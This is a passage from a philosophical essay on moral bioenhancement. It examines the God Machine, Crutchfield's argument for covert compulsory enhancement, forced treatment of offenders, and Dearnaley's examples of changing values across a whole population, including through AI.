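In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the God Machine's power itself, drawing on Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. On this account, a person is unfree if somebody else has unchecked power over her, even if they never use it, so a slave with an indulgent master is still unfree. By this reasoning, the God Machine would make even a woman who never considers a crime less free, because she would control her own mind only as long as the machine allowed it.

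Harris's objection also confuses the freedom to do something wrong with the freedom to choose to do it. Jonathan Pugh explains in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that a device that takes away only someone's freedom to act may leave his immoral motives as they were, so by some definitions it isn't a moral enhancement. A machine that froze a murderer's arm instead of changing his mind would save the victim just as well, and the man would still know what he had wanted to do. The need to protect victims therefore justifies stopping the act, but it gives no further reason to alter the man's mind if something less intrusive would work.

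Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend the God Machine by arguing that it would leave people extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies its restrictions. They also argue that effective moral bioenhancement depends on moral reasoning and doesn't undermine it. They now say that a mechanism that simply stops people from deciding to do wrong isn't moral enhancement in their sense, because it doesn't make anyone more motivated to do right. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, still asks whether anything could count as moral enhancement if it prevented people from autonomously choosing to try to be good. A drug that increased someone's concern for others and left them to decide what to do would be less open to this objection than the God Machine, but also less certain to prevent a catastrophe.

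### A programme that nobody knows about

*Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (Crutchfield, 2019) argues that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be secret. Crutchfield assumes that the enhancement is necessary to prevent a catastrophe, safe and effective. He treats it as a public health measure, like quarantine or fluoride in drinking water, and compares a secret programme with an open one. People who refuse vaccines would presumably refuse a compulsory moral drug too.

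In the open version, children receive the enhancement at the doctor's and it goes on their health records. In the covert version, they receive it along with their vaccinations. Their parents aren't told, it isn't on their records, and only a few people know the programme exists. Crutchfield also suggests delivering it through the water supply or the ventilation of public buildings.

He argues that the covert version does better by several standards that public health experts use. It would reach more people and spare them the distress of knowing they had been altered against their will. It would restrict liberty less, because the state would have no refusers to fine, isolate or imprison. It would also be more equal, since rich people couldn't pay a penalty to avoid it. He accepts that the open version is better for transparency and solidarity, and perhaps for trust, but thinks these matter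 less.

The argument about liberty depends on counting only the restrictions people notice. A burglar who empties a house while the owners are away threatens no one, but he respects their property no more than a robber does. The covert programme needs no penalties because it takes away the chance to refuse, whereas a person threatened with a penalty can still refuse and accept it.

Crutchfield replies that secrecy would protect a person's autonomy. He says that an autonomous person must be able to embrace her values as her own, and that this is harder if she knows the state put them there. But secrecy makes the approval problem worse. Someone who accepts her new values only because nobody has told her where they came from is less able to judge them. By the same reasoning, the barista who secretly drugged his customer's coffee would have respected the customer more than one who admitted it.

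Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. If the enhancement caused apathy twenty years later, doctors would see the apathy but have no record of the treatment. Crutchfield considers the possibility that one in ten people would suffer a terrible side effect, and says the covert version would still be preferable if the programme were necessary and the covert and open versions were about equally safe. But the covert version would probably be less safe over time, because patients and doctors can report that a treatment has gone wrong only if they know about it.

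Alexander Zambrano made two other criticisms. He argued that covert enhancement fails the conditions under which a public health measure may restrict liberty, and that it undermines autonomy more than open enhancement does. Crutchfield summarizes and rejects both criticisms in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019).

In the original article, Crutchfield points out that his conclusion "cuts both ways". Someone who thinks a government should never secretly alter its citizens' morals can accept his reasoning and conclude that enhancement shouldn't be compulsory either. He has since taken the other direction, arguing in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021) that everyone should receive, without knowing it, a substance that makes people morally better. The earlier argument seems more useful as a warning that a compulsory programme could easily become a secret one,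 because officials have a strong reason to stop telling people about it if total coverage is essential and people will resist.

### What a crime allows the state to do

Most people in Crutchfield's programme have done nothing wrong. Offenders are a different case because states already imprison them without their consent. In 2014 Thomas Douglas asked why, if prison is permissible, a state may not also impose some medical interventions to prevent reoffending, such as a drug that lowers a sex offender's sex drive.

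The usual objection to forcibly treating offenders is that it violates their right to bodily integrity. But offenders also have a right to move about freely and to see whom they like, and most people accept that they can lose much of that right for a while if they commit a serious crime. Anyone who thinks that no crime can weaken the right to bodily integrity has to explain why it is so much more robust. That is difficult for minor interventions, since many people would prefer a monthly injection to ten years in a cell.

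A better objection appeals to mental integrity. A prisoner can still think his sentence is unjust, whereas a drug that changed his values could remove that belief along with the criminal tendency. Defenders of Douglas's argument can reply that prison changes minds too, often for the worse, through fear, boredom and the company of other criminals. A prisoner has some chance to resist those influences, though he may not succeed over a ten-year sentence. Douglas's later defence of a right against mental interference doesn't contradict his argument about prison, because someone who commits a crime might forfeit part of that right too.

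The objection to altering a mind without consent is strongest when the change is to the person's values. If a drug weakens the violent rages of a man who is ashamed of them, he keeps the values he needs to judge the drug and complain about it. If the drug instead made him approve of the government that imprisoned him, it would serve the same purpose as political indoctrination.

Altering an offender's mind may also have permanent effects. A prison sentence ends, and a court that discovers a mistake can release an innocent prisoner, though it can't give him back the lost years. If the state has altered his personality, the court might not be able to restore it. So even if Douglas is right, the argument supports only interventions that wear off by the end of the sentence, since the state's claim on the offender ends then too.

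*Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* notes that the case for coercion can seem especially compelling for people with psychopathic tendencies, because they already face punishment. But only those who have committed crimes face punishment. Douglas's argument depends on what an offender has done, so it doesn't support forcing treatment on someone because of a diagnosis or because a brain scan suggests that he might offend.

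### Changing a whole population

A society could also decide to change its members' values before anyone had done anything wrong. Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer who writes about alignment, thinks advanced AI would make this much easier. He compares AI systems that try to give people whatever they value, and can also change what people value, to a self-driving car programmed to go wherever a weather vane on its front points. The car's movement affects the vane, so nobody can predict where the car will end up.

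In his first example, Dearnaley supposes, for the sake of argument, that psychopathy is mostly genetic, that 2 to 4 percent of people have it, and that doctors could prevent it by editing an infant's genes. Most people would be glad to see it disappear, but many psychopaths would not, because they see their lack of conscience as an advantage. Dearnaley sees no workable compromise. He predicts that the majority would win and thinks he would agree with them, though he feels squeamish about it.

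In a world of 8 billion people, 2 to 4 percent is 160 to 320 million. A vote could overrule them, as votes often overrule minorities. But one reason for losers to accept a vote is that they can keep arguing and may win the next one. A vote to edit a point of view out of the next generation would also remove the future voters who would have held it. If someone later asked whether the change had been right, nearly everyone able to answer would have the values it produced.

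The infants couldn't consent, and their parents' permission might not be enough. Parents make medical decisions based on what is good for their child, but this treatment would be meant mainly to protect other people. It might also benefit the child, who could have closer friendships and stay out of prison. A parent who chose it for those reasons would be acting more like an ordinary parent than one who chose it because the state wanted fewer criminals.

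Dearnaley's other example is war. People find it easier to kill enemies whom they have stopped seeing as fully human. He imagines genetically removing the capacity to dehumanize others, which would make every war feel more like the beginning of a civil war. But a country that did this would be at a military disadvantage against a neighbour that didn't. He therefore suggests a change that would let people dehumanize only a group that has already dehumanized others. If everyone had this version, nobody would dehumanize others first, except after a serious misunderstanding or a very successful campaign of lies.

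This example shows why individual consent isn't enough to settle whether to change a population. Whether the simple version is good for you depends on who else has it. You might sensibly agree to become unable to hate an enemy if your enemies did the same, and refuse otherwise. Your decision also affects people who haven't agreed to it, since your neighbours may depend on you to help defend them.

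Even a change that every recipient wants can harm somebody else. Suppose deafness became curable and every deaf child's parents chose the cure. Each decision might be good for the child, but the youngest people who remained deaf would see their language lose its speakers and their community die out. Nobody would have asked their permission, and they would have no right to stop other families from choosing the cure. Giving everyone a veto wouldn't solve this, because one person could then deny the cure to everyone else. A society would have to decide what it owes those who lose by the change, such as continued schooling and services in sign language.

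Dearnaley worries that a long series of such changes could leave people unrecognizable as human, even if each generation approved of the next step. He tentatively proposes that AI systems give weight only to values that a species could hold and still survive with Stone Age technology. If psychopathy would have re-emerged in those conditions, the systems would keep counting what psychopaths would have wanted, even after none were left. The change to warfare would meet the standard, because tribes that had it could hold their own against tribes that didn't. The proposal would limit how far values could drift and give a vanished minority some continuing influence. But the ability to survive is a strange test of whether a value deserves respect, since cruelty may also have helped some tribes survive.

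Ammann would refuse to press a button that would make the whole world peaceful. If wars would otherwise kill 100,000 people a year, up to three million might die while a slower method took thirty years to work, and Savulescu and Persson could fairly ask what she would say to the victims. But the button would change everyone at once, so nobody would still have their old values and be able to notice a fault. If it made people unable to fight at all, a single person it missed could rule the rest.

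There would be less reason to force people to accept a change like Dearnaley's second version. People who had it could still defend themselves against those who had refused, so the change wouldn't have to reach everyone to be safe. Volunteers could try it first, other people could watch how they behaved in a quarrel, and anyone who disliked the result could decline it.
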